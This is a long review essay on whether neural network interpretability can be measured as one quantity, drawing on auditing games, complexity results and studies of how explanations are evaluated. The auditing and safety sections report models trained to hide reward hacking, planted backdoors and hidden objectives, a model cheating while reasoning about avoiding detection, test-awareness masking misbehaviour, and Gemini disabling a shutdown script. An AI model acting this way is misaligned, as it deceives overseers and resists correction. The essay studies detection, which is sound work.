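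However, these translations failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

### What restricting the translation costs

The natural reply is to allow only simple translations. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations. They discuss a network that takes two pairs of objects and answers yes if the objects are identical in both pairs or different in both. It might compare the objects within each pair and then compare the results. Researchers could not find these steps in groups of single units, but found them after rotating a layer.

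Linear translations such as rotations make the test informative again. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the fit under linear translations roughly followed the model's ability to do the task during training. An algorithm the network could not run no longer fitted it perfectly.

The class of translations allowed can also determine which scores are higher. On the matching task, linear translations fitted the first layer of a small network much better than the third, whereas flexible ones fitted all the layers almost perfectly. Rankings of networks by interpretability could change in the same way. If A's best scores are 0.90 with linear translations and 0.95 with flexible ones, and B's are 0.60 and 1.00, then A ranks above B with linear translations but below it with flexible ones. One could penalize complex translations instead of banning them, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled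 way to decide how much accuracy should justify a more complex translation.

Choosing linear translations also assumes that networks store information along straight lines. Geiger and colleagues describe an exception that Róbert Csordás and others found in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of the activations gives the symbol, and their size gives its position in the sequence. A person can understand this scheme from a one-sentence description, but the network would get a lower score for using it if only linear translations were permitted.

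Linear translations are not always safe either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra unit that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" and has no outgoing connections. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular (−0.5) or plural (+0.5). For "The man next to the counter", the gender and verb values are −1 and −0.5. Suppose we take the direction halfway between these two, at 45 degrees to each, and replace the value along it with the value from a sentence about a woman. This raises the value by √2, which adds 1 to both original values and gives 0 and +0.5. The verb changes from "is" to "are". By this test, the verb's number appears to depend on the noun's gender, although nothing in the model uses the gender unit.

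Somebody added the unit in this example, but the same paper also reports such "parasite features" in pretrained models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The translations in those cases were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. So limiting the translations rules out the universal fit in the theorem but still allows some explanations that misdescribe the network.

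### What would count as a natural decomposition

The choice of decomposition would do little harm to the view that interpretability is a single quantity if one decomposition were clearly natural. A decomposition might count as natural because the network's own arithmetic singles it out, as ReLU does with units, because independent runs rediscover it, or because it scores far above random baselines. These signs can conflict. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than ReLU ones across random starts, yet a TopK autoencoder recovered the most true features from the artificial data, so consistency across runs does not guarantee that the features found are correct.

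Geiger and colleagues put more weight on prediction. If a child matches shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we expect the child to do the same with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. An explanation of a network should extend to new cases in the same way. They argue that this is most likely when the explanation uses "vehicles native to how the system works", meaning parts or patterns that the network relies on when it handles new inputs. The flexible translations that failed on unfamiliar names would not qualify. In a study they cite, explanations based on linear translations did help predict how language models would behave on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

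Testing a translation's predictions on new inputs is a better guide than fit alone, because it can reveal that the translation has merely memorised its examples. But someone has to decide which new inputs matter, since a translation might work for new names and fail for new languages. Geiger and colleagues think that the right restrictions may differ between kinds of system and tasks, and that they depend on what people want to explain. That would make it hard to compare a network whose features lie along lines with one that stores them in an onion-like structure, because the fairest reading of each would use different rules.

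Researchers disagree about whether to keep looking for a single natural decomposition. Barez and colleagues list "ambitious interpretability", which aims to understand a network's mechanisms completely, among six current approaches to the field. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as a search for the one true algorithm, but instead treats explanations as models that are good or bad for a given set of questions. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activation space. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

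Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, are more hopeful. They want a layer's features to correspond one to one with a set of meaningful concepts, and they assume that each layer has an ideal number of features. A dictionary with fewer must omit concepts or make some features cover several, while one with more must contain features that are never active or that duplicate others. A dictionary that met these conditions would be a strong candidate for the decomposition to use when scoring a network's interpretability.

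The dictionaries they tested fall short of this because, across hundreds of autoencoders, the features that contributed most to the activations tended to be less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Average interpretability will therefore be higher when every feature counts equally than when features are weighted by their contribution, even for the same network and dictionary.

Zhang and Wang define the correspondence for a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, so the ideal number depends on the level chosen. Someone who accepts one feature for all chemical elements and someone who wants a separate feature for each element would expect different ideal numbers for the same layer, and would disagree about which dictionary is best.

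## Answering specific safety questions versus understanding the whole network

People who disagree about the best dictionary for a layer can still agree on whether someone used one to find a planted flaw. Researchers could therefore measure what people can find out about a network instead of how much of it they have explained.

Global understanding is the share of a network's whole computation that people can explain. One way to estimate it is to replace the network's activations with the ones an explanation predicts and measure how much of its performance remains. Answerability is how accurately, and with how little effort, people can use a given method to answer one stated question, such as whether a language model has a hidden objective. For example, an engineer with a sparse autoencoder and two days might answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

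If interpretability is a single quantity, a network that is easier to understand as a whole should usually be easier to answer questions about too. The choice of question should then have little effect on how networks rank.

### Simple models that swap places

For some kinds of model, one can prove that the question does matter. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three kinds by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions. All three take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output:

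- A decision diagram is a flow chart of questions about the inputs. Its branches can rejoin, but no path asks the same question twice. Decision trees are a special case.
- A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold.
- A multilayer perceptron is a neural network with layers of ReLU units between the inputs and the output.

Suppose a bank uses a perceptron that gives three points for a steady job, two for savings, two for a guarantor and one for an existing account. It approves anyone with at least five points. An applicant with everything except a guarantor gets six points and the loan. People could ask several questions about this decision:

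- What is the smallest change that would reverse it? Losing the job is enough, because it leaves only three points.
- What is the smallest sufficient reason for it, meaning the fewest inputs that guarantee approval whatever the others are? The job and the savings are enough, and no single input is.
- If we fix only the job, how many completions (ways of filling in the other three inputs) lead to approval? Six of the eight do.

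One can check all 16 combinations of four inputs, but checking every combination is impractical with many inputs, so it matters whether a shortcut exists. Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard each question is in the worst case, and included the easier task of checking a proposed sufficient reason.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
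| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other labels mark problems that no algorithm can solve in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

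The task in the second row is easier for perceptrons than for decision diagrams, and the reverse is true in the last row. To find the smallest sufficient reason in a perceptron, one can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the decision and keep the top few. That doesn't work for a decision tree, where the importance of an input depends on the path. Counting is easy in a diagram, because one can start at the end points and add the counts from the two branches at each question. In a perceptron, one has to count all the combinations of weights that reach the threshold, and no general shortcut for an exact count is known.

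This is the crossing pattern that no single score can reproduce, and noise can't explain it here. But the pattern appears only if one needs an exact count. Barceló and colleagues also show that one can efficiently estimate a perceptron's count to within any chosen percentage. Someone who would accept an estimate would have no reason to rank perceptrons below diagrams on any of these questions. So the ranking depends on both the question and how accurate the answer must be.

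Every question is harder to answer for multilayer perceptrons than for decision diagrams. Every question is also harder for them than for perceptrons, except exact counting, which is equally hard for both. This supports the common belief that neural networks are less interpretable than simpler models, and it fits the earlier suggestion that easy comparisons give the same result on any reasonable question.

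Finding the smallest change is also harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, provided that the weights are not too precise and a further assumption about complexity holds. The proof needs a gap of about this size, so it does not show that the problem is harder for 12 layers than for 6. Like the other results, this one involves no human readers and concerns the worst case in a whole class of models, so it can't be used to rank two particular networks. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking depends on which questions one picks, and they call finding a definition that avoids this a challenging problem.

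### Auditing games

Nobody has proved how hard it is to tell whether a language model has a hidden objective, so researchers test this with auditing games like the one Hubinger described. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This suggests that access to the weights and training data helps, but it doesn't show how much of the help came from looking inside the network.

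Human teams can't play again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B by planting 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in four ways each. They taught each model its behaviour through either sample conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two kinds of training to discourage it from confessing. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

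It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model. This tool had a helper model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, which brought out material from the target's training. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, and steering the target towards honesty cut success to 22.3%, partly because the target then admitted to faults it didn't have.

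The results behind these averages differ widely between questions. On models that had learned from documents to express scepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. On models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, no tool that used the model's internals helped, but having the model write the user's side of the conversation did.

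How the behaviour got into the model also mattered. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest of the four types of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both had the same 14 behaviours and started from the same network. This may be because some models showed the behaviour more often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food or to bring up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each behaviour and adjusted the training until the models showed the behaviour about equally often.

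Large differences remained between training methods. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it only by imitating those models' outputs. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the gaps between training methods are probably not due to chance. To that extent, how well a given tool can answer a given question about a network is a real property of that network.

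Szablewski and colleagues found that the ranking of training methods rarely carried over from one behaviour or base model to another, so we can't conclude that the networks have a general degree of interpretability. For the Italian-food models, the oracle's success varied a great deal when it could compare each model with its ancestor, but hardly at all when it could not. The models had about a billion parameters and harmless quirks. The tools often did poorly, so better ones might produce more consistent rankings.

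An audit can also succeed because a model readily discloses what the auditor is looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models with planted biases and audited them without internal tools. The success of these audits correlated at 0.79 with how often a model put its bias into words. A score from such an audit therefore partly measures how much the model discloses.

Some methods that use a model's internals do very well under favourable conditions. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tested one on Mistral and Qwen models with planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The method removes whatever can be explained by features shared with other models, then looks for features in what is left. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs. But the ranking relied on comparing text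 that showed the objective with text that didn't, and an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for can't sort text that way.

Auditing games also tend not to measure false alarms, although someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often a method raises them as well as how often it misses a hidden objective. All 56 models in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses were not penalised as long as one of the agent's ten guesses was right. If 1 in 100 new models has a hidden objective, a method that detects 58% of those but also flags 10% of the others would mostly raise false alarms. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 58 that have a hidden objective and 990 that do not, so fewer than 6% of its alarms would be correct.

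### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that had helped in auditing games also help with naturally occurring behaviour. An AI agent looked for odd responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. Each investigation cost one or two dollars. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the code's "max" and "min" parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

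Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then had to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, all failed to improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they show up as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned. With natural behaviour, the cause is usually visible in the prompt, and the difficulty is recognising it as the cause. The written descriptions of activations explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

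The test covered only tools that read activations, and Opus was not allowed to change anything inside the network. Someone with access to the model could also just run the edited prompt. Karvonen and colleagues therefore see the result mainly as a bad sign for harder questions that no such experiment can settle.

Developers already use evidence from a model's internals to address specific safety questions in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview included a section analysing the model's internals, including large-scale monitoring of its activations during training. In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware these actions are transgressive. Anthropic's *Natural Language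 Autoencoders* describes a case in which Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while its activations indicated it was thinking about how to avoid detection.

These findings answer particular questions about particular models and don't give a score for the whole network. Their reliability is hard to judge because nobody independently knows the right answers. Karvonen and colleagues note that the cards mostly present such findings with caveats. They also found that in every published case where natural-language autoencoders had produced a possible cause for a model's strange behaviour, Opus could guess the same cause from a description of the behaviour.

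### The pragmatic programme

Some researchers think answering specific questions should be the field's main measure of success. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team published in December 2025, explains why the team no longer aims mainly to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges most of its work by proxy tasks, such as extracting a planted goal, which are measurable stand-ins for problems that matter for the safety of future AI.

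One reason is that the team was unsure what its earlier scores meant. In 2024 it worked on sparse autoencoders that rebuild activations with less error. Zero error would have been excellent but looked unrealistic, and nobody could say what a lower, non-zero error would let people do. The team learned more from trying to use the features. For example, it expected classifiers built on sparse features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or thing.

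Nanda's team uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to show that partial understanding can be enough. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in it, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The true rate may not be 8%, because the intervention only partly removed the awareness and may have had side effects.

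Some safety questions can be answered without examining the network's internals. In another case from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, it always complied. Its resistance was easy to explain, even though its internals were no better understood than before.

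Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging research by its actionability, meaning how far its findings lead people to make decisions outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made. They grade a proposed action by how concrete it is and how well it has been validated. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both, while a method for editing a model with exact instructions and evidence that it works scores high.

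Actionability is a property of a piece of research rather than of a network, and it depends on who will act, so it fits the relational view. Krishnan thinks people should pursue their underlying aims directly where they can. Orgad and colleagues do not go that far. They argue that alignment concerns what a model optimises for, and that nobody can fully establish this without interpretability.

### The ambitious programme

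In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of understanding networks completely. Gao compares testing one hypothesis at a time to debugging a program by printing out a few values. A proper debugger can suddenly reveal that many of a programmer's assumptions were wrong, including some the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

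Nanda's team worries that research without a practical task lacks feedback. Gao replies that there are demanding tests of understanding itself. Researchers can replace activations with values predicted from a feature's explanation, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and check whether the network still performs as well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests, which leaves plenty of room for progress. But a test on which everything scores zero can't rank networks or show a trend, so for now anyone comparing networks has to use weaker tests.

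In 2022, researchers explained how a model chooses the right name to complete a sentence. Their explanation was a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. Each head has 64 channels. Gao reports that researchers can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They did so in new models trained to have few connections, so the progress is partly in building interpretable networks and not only in interpreting existing ones.

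One commenter on Gao's essay questioned whether the two goals are as different as they seem, arguing that answering even one question with certainty requires knowing about the whole network, because something elsewhere in it could invalidate the answer. They thought this was unattainable, and that an ambitious programme that settles for fairly reliable answers is hard to distinguish from a pragmatic one. Answering a question with 100% accuracy would require understanding nearly the whole network, while 80% accuracy might require understanding very little of it, which is another reason to state the accuracy along with the question.

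### Questions that nobody asked

The main objection to measuring interpretability by a list of questions is that the list may not include one about the dangerous property. Sonnet 4.5 is a mild example. Tests of how often it misbehaved gave reassuring results, but these were misleading until someone also checked whether the model had detected that it was being tested.

*AuditBench* shows that a list can even make an agent worse at finding some problems. In one condition, the agent could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester that worked through 106 standard instructions, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. The agent then detected models' deference to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it detected the withholding of information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents with the summaries relied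 on them too heavily and explored less on their own.

One reply is to ask broader questions. In the game that Marks and colleagues ran, the teams had no list to work through and had to find out whether anything was wrong. Researchers can measure success at that too, just as they can on a narrow question. Researchers in the pragmatic programme also value tools that suggest hypotheses nobody had thought of. Broader questions weaken the objection but don't remove it, because researchers can only score an open-ended search against flaws they know about. They have usually planted those flaws themselves, and planted flaws seem easier to find than natural ones.

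Trying to understand the whole network avoids relying on a list of safety questions, but a score for overall understanding can rise while the dangerous part stays unexplained. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a rare phrase, which happens once in 10,000 prompts. Researchers score their understanding by the share of prompts for which they can explain the model's output, and they start with the most common mechanisms because those raise the score fastest. The score can go from 90% to 99.9% without anyone looking at the mechanism behind the insecure code, since it accounts for only 0.01% of prompts.

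If researchers have explained only 70% of a second model, but that 70% includes a similar mechanism, the first model still has a much higher global score. But the second model ranks higher for someone who wants to know whether a model writes insecure code on purpose.

A score of 99% can still be reassuring, depending on what causes the gaps. Rob Wiblin, summarising a 2025 interview with Nanda, wrote that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if combined with other techniques. If a model has a deceptive thought on ten occasions and the tools have an independent 10% chance of missing it each time, the chance of missing it every time is one in ten billion. But if that thought is among the 10% of concepts that the tools never pick up, they will miss it on all ten occasions.

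The same reasoning applies to parts of a network. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a network contains a dangerous mechanism, and that researchers would recognise it if they explained the part that contains it. They explain 99% of the network and find nothing. If the mechanism was equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it exists falls to about 0.1%. If the mechanism, assuming it exists, had a 50% chance of being in the unexplained 1%, the chance that it exists is still about 5%.

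There is reason to expect dangerous mechanisms to be over-represented in the unexplained part of a network. They may be rare, training may have taught the model to hide them, and researchers naturally explain the easiest parts first. Gao says that, even in the models with few connections, randomly chosen neurons are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits researchers have isolated, so the explained part of a network is not a random sample of it.

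Auditing games could help estimate how much this matters. One group would plant mechanisms in many networks, and another would explain as much of each network as possible without knowing what to look for. The share of planted mechanisms left in the unexplained part would show how far to trust a global score of 99%. The estimate would probably be too optimistic for mechanisms that nobody planted.

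## Evaluation by real tasks, by simplified human tests and by automatic proxies

Auditing games test what people can learn about a network, but they take a lot of work, so most researchers use simpler tests, such as asking volunteers to predict a model's output or computing a score with a formula. These tests are useful measures of interpretability only if their results are related to what people can do with a network in practice.

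### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do a real task. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with it, and researchers score the diagnoses. For other tasks, they might count the errors users find or the new facts they discover. A useful baseline is how well people do with explanations written by other people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an example in which 70 healthcare professionals used one of three dashboards to edit a model's training data and retrain the model. The score was the gain in the model's accuracy, which was largest with the dashboard that explained both the data and the model. A good result is strong evidence that an explanation helps those users with that task, but experts'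 time is expensive, and the result may not carry over to other tasks.

In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They usually need no special training. This kind of test suits general claims, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three examples:

- Forced choice: people see two explanations and pick the better one.
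- Forward simulation: people see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output.
- Counterfactual simulation: people see an explanation, an input and an output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

The bank's perceptron gives three points for a steady job, two each for savings and a guarantor, and one for an existing account, and an applicant needs at least five points to get a loan. In forward simulation, people who have seen these points might have to predict the decision for an applicant with everything except a job, who gets five points and the loan. In counterfactual simulation, they might be told that the bank has refused someone who has only a job and be asked what change would get that person the loan. "Add savings" would be a correct answer. Both tasks test whether people know what the model does, so it doesn't matter whether the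 bank's decision is a good one.

Tests like these are fairly cheap. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid the 3,800 participants in their four experiments about $7,300 in total. Smaller studies are common, and participants are not always typical of the public. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) relied on 28 volunteers, all students and mostly frequent users of language models.

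Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. Researchers choose a formula, such as the number of nonzero weights, and compute it for each model or explanation. This is usually the cheapest kind of evaluation, but it directly supports only claims about the formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it most appropriate once someone has validated the formula as a proxy, for example in a human-grounded experiment. A researcher could then show that a new method produces sparser models and infer that people will find them easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept formulas when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

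### From formula to real task

To use a formula as evidence about real users, one must infer that models with better scores will do better in a simplified human test, and that models that do better in that test will also serve people better in the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed both links as open problems. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, a later paper by Liao, Zhang, Doshi-Velez and others, still described the design of simplified tasks that capture real needs as an open question.

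An automatic proxy can correlate fairly strongly with a simplified human test, and the test with success at the real task, even if the proxy is unrelated to the task. Suppose both correlations are 0.7. If the proxy is related to the task only through what the human test measures, the proxy and the task correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Without that assumption, their correlation could be anything from −0.02 to 1. If both correlations are 0.9, the lowest possible value is 0.62. Checking the proxy directly against the real task at least once would avoid the problem.

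Human tests also depend on automatic ones. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model really uses, and *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, argues that explanations should pass automatic tests of faithfulness before researchers show them to people. Otherwise, a study may measure only a placebo effect. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can't easily check faithfulness themselves. If a heatmap for a photograph of a dog highlights the grass, the heatmap may be wrong, or the model may really be relying on the grass, and a viewer can't tell which. Some formulas compare an explanation with the model itself, so they are more than a substitute for human judgement.

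### Comparing formulas with ratings

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested one part of the first link. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the output, for example that a model would have classified a mushroom as edible if it had smelled different. They generated such explanations for models that classify mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, and recruited 167 people online to rate 85 of them for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. About 24 people rated each explanation. They compared the ratings with seven automatic metrics, including how many features the explanation changes and how far it moves the input.

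Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating, at 0.31. It measures how much closer the altered case is to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six metrics had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value. Some correlations changed sign between datasets. For example, diversity, which measures how unrelated the changed features are to each other, correlated negatively with people's satisfaction for mushrooms and positively for obesity.

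Combining metrics didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of metrics with five kinds of predictive model. On average, even the best kind predicted the ratings less accurately than guessing the mean rating every time.

The study had only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, enough to detect correlations of 0.5 or more reliably but not weaker ones. Individual raters also agreed little with each other, and noisy ratings reduce any correlation. Seven metrics, six ratings (counting the average) and three datasets gave 126 correlations, so about six would look significant by chance. The changes in the correlations' direction are therefore less certain than the finding that no metric was a close substitute for the ratings. The study also didn't measure whether the explanations helped people do a task, and people may like explanations that don't help them.

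People's ratings of the five qualities mostly rose and fell together, and a single component accounted for 74% of the variance. The ratings may reflect one underlying quality, which would support the scalar view, or people who like an explanation may give it good marks for everything.

### Comparing formulas with each other

Metrics that measure the same thing should at least agree with each other. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026) compared 17 metrics on 13 methods for explaining models that process documents such as forms and receipts. Most of these methods score how much each word or patch of the page contributed to the model's answer. Many faithfulness metrics measure how much the model's output changes when the parts scored as important are removed.

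Five of the faithfulness metrics ranked the methods in much the same order. A sixth agreed with them moderately, while two others, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with the rest. Monotonicity is 1 if the output changes steadily in one direction as parts of the document change, and 0 if it doesn't. Even minor noise is enough to produce a 0, so most of the scores were 0. Infidelity had nearly the same value for almost all the methods. The disagreement is better evidence that these two metrics failed in this setting than that there are several kinds of faithfulness.

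The agreement among the other five metrics is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all remove parts of the input, divide it into the same words and patches, and replace what they remove with the same blanks. An error in any of these choices could affect all five in the same way. *DocXEval* didn't compare the metrics with human performance.

Metrics for different qualities can rank the same method very differently. One method based on a model's attention ranked first for robustness, meaning that its explanations changed little when the input changed slightly. But it was among the worst on measures of complexity. A single score for these explanations would depend on how much weight each quality gets.

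Researchers can test a metric without human participants by deliberately damaging an explanation and checking whether its score falls. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) did this with six metrics in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. Infidelity failed to detect a shuffled explanation, and measures of complexity and sparseness gave damaged explanations better scores than intact ones. Complexity and sparseness measure only how concise an explanation is, so an incorrect explanation can still score well on them.

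Selbæk and Hammer propose an automatic version of forward simulation. A fixed rule takes the effect of each feature from the explanation, adds the effects and compares the total with the model's output on new cases. For the bank's perceptron, this would reproduce every applicant's points exactly. For a network that computes XOR, the average effect of each input is zero if all combinations of inputs are equally common. The rule would then make the same prediction every time, although a person can understand the network from one sentence. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that they measure what one formula can extract from an explanation, not what a person can understand.

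### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Results on simplified tests can also fail to predict results on real tasks. In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues presented a pricing model in four versions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and people saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The predictions were the same in all four versions, so any differences in how people did came from the presentation.

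The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new apartments, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Their simulation error was the difference between their guess and the model's prediction. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model had the smallest simulation errors, but on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Participants would have estimated prices more accurately, on average, by accepting the model's prediction.

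The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. All four groups with a model gave higher estimates than the group without one, and people who could see the coefficients corrected the inflated prediction less than people who could not. The visible two-feature model would therefore have come out ahead on a simulation test but behind the models with hidden workings on a test of whether people catch this mistake.

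Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran three more experiments to look for the cause. The result held in the second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average. It disappeared in the third, where about 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, except among those who saw a message that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suggest that the coefficients overwhelmed people with information and distracted them from the odd layout. In the first two experiments, people's own guesses about the model may also have influenced their final estimates.

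This is strong evidence that people can predict a model well and still miss its mistakes, because the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and repeated the main result. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens, since the experiments used one kind of model, members of the public, and only one or two unusual apartments each. The harm from visible coefficients also depended on the order of the questions and on a one-line warning. Anyone ranking models by how well people catch their errors would have to keep such details the same for every model.

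### Predicting an AI and working with one

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified test with a more realistic one. Both used photographs of 24 meals and the question of whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. It explained its answers either inductively, by showing four meals it had classed as similar, or deductively, by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

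In the simplified test, 183 people predicted the AI's answers, and they were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In the realistic test, 102 people answered the question about fat themselves. Those with no AI were right 46% of the time, those who saw only its answers 68%, and those who also saw explanations 74%. The kind of explanation made no significant difference overall, but it did when the AI was wrong:

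| AI's answer | Accuracy with inductive explanations | Accuracy with deductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78% | 81% |
| Wrong | 63% | 48% |

The simplified test did not show this. Even when the AI's explanations contained mistakes, people predicted its answers about equally well with either kind of explanation (40% and 41%). In the simplified test, 62% preferred the AI with inductive explanations, but in the realistic test 63% preferred the AI with deductive ones. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

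Which kind of explanation is better depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, inductive explanations would lead to more correct answers overall whenever the AI was wrong more than one time in six. With a more accurate AI, deductive explanations would lead to slightly more correct answers, though the gap between 78% and 81% may be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect the cause is attention. People who have to predict an AI's decisions must study its explanations, while people making their own decisions can ignore them. In a third study, 11 people did the realistic task while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred inductive explanations, as in the simplified test. The sample is small, but the result suggests that thinking aloud made people pay more attention to the explanations.

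One response is to design the simplified test around what the real task requires. Liao and colleagues note that people who work with an AI need to know when not to rely on it, and that forward simulation, which asks them to predict its outputs, does not test this. They suggest asking people to judge from an explanation whether the AI's prediction is uncertain. This test would be almost as easy to run as forward simulation, but researchers would still have to check that doing well on it predicts success at the real task.

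### Problems with the three categories

The realistic test was still a short online quiz with a simulated AI. Buçinca and colleagues class it as application-grounded because the participants were the kind of people who would use such a system, though Doshi-Velez and Kim mostly had experts in mind for that category. Dembinsky and colleagues, who reviewed 362 publications on automatic metrics, group tests with experts and tests with other people together. It is often unclear how realistic a task has to be to count as real.

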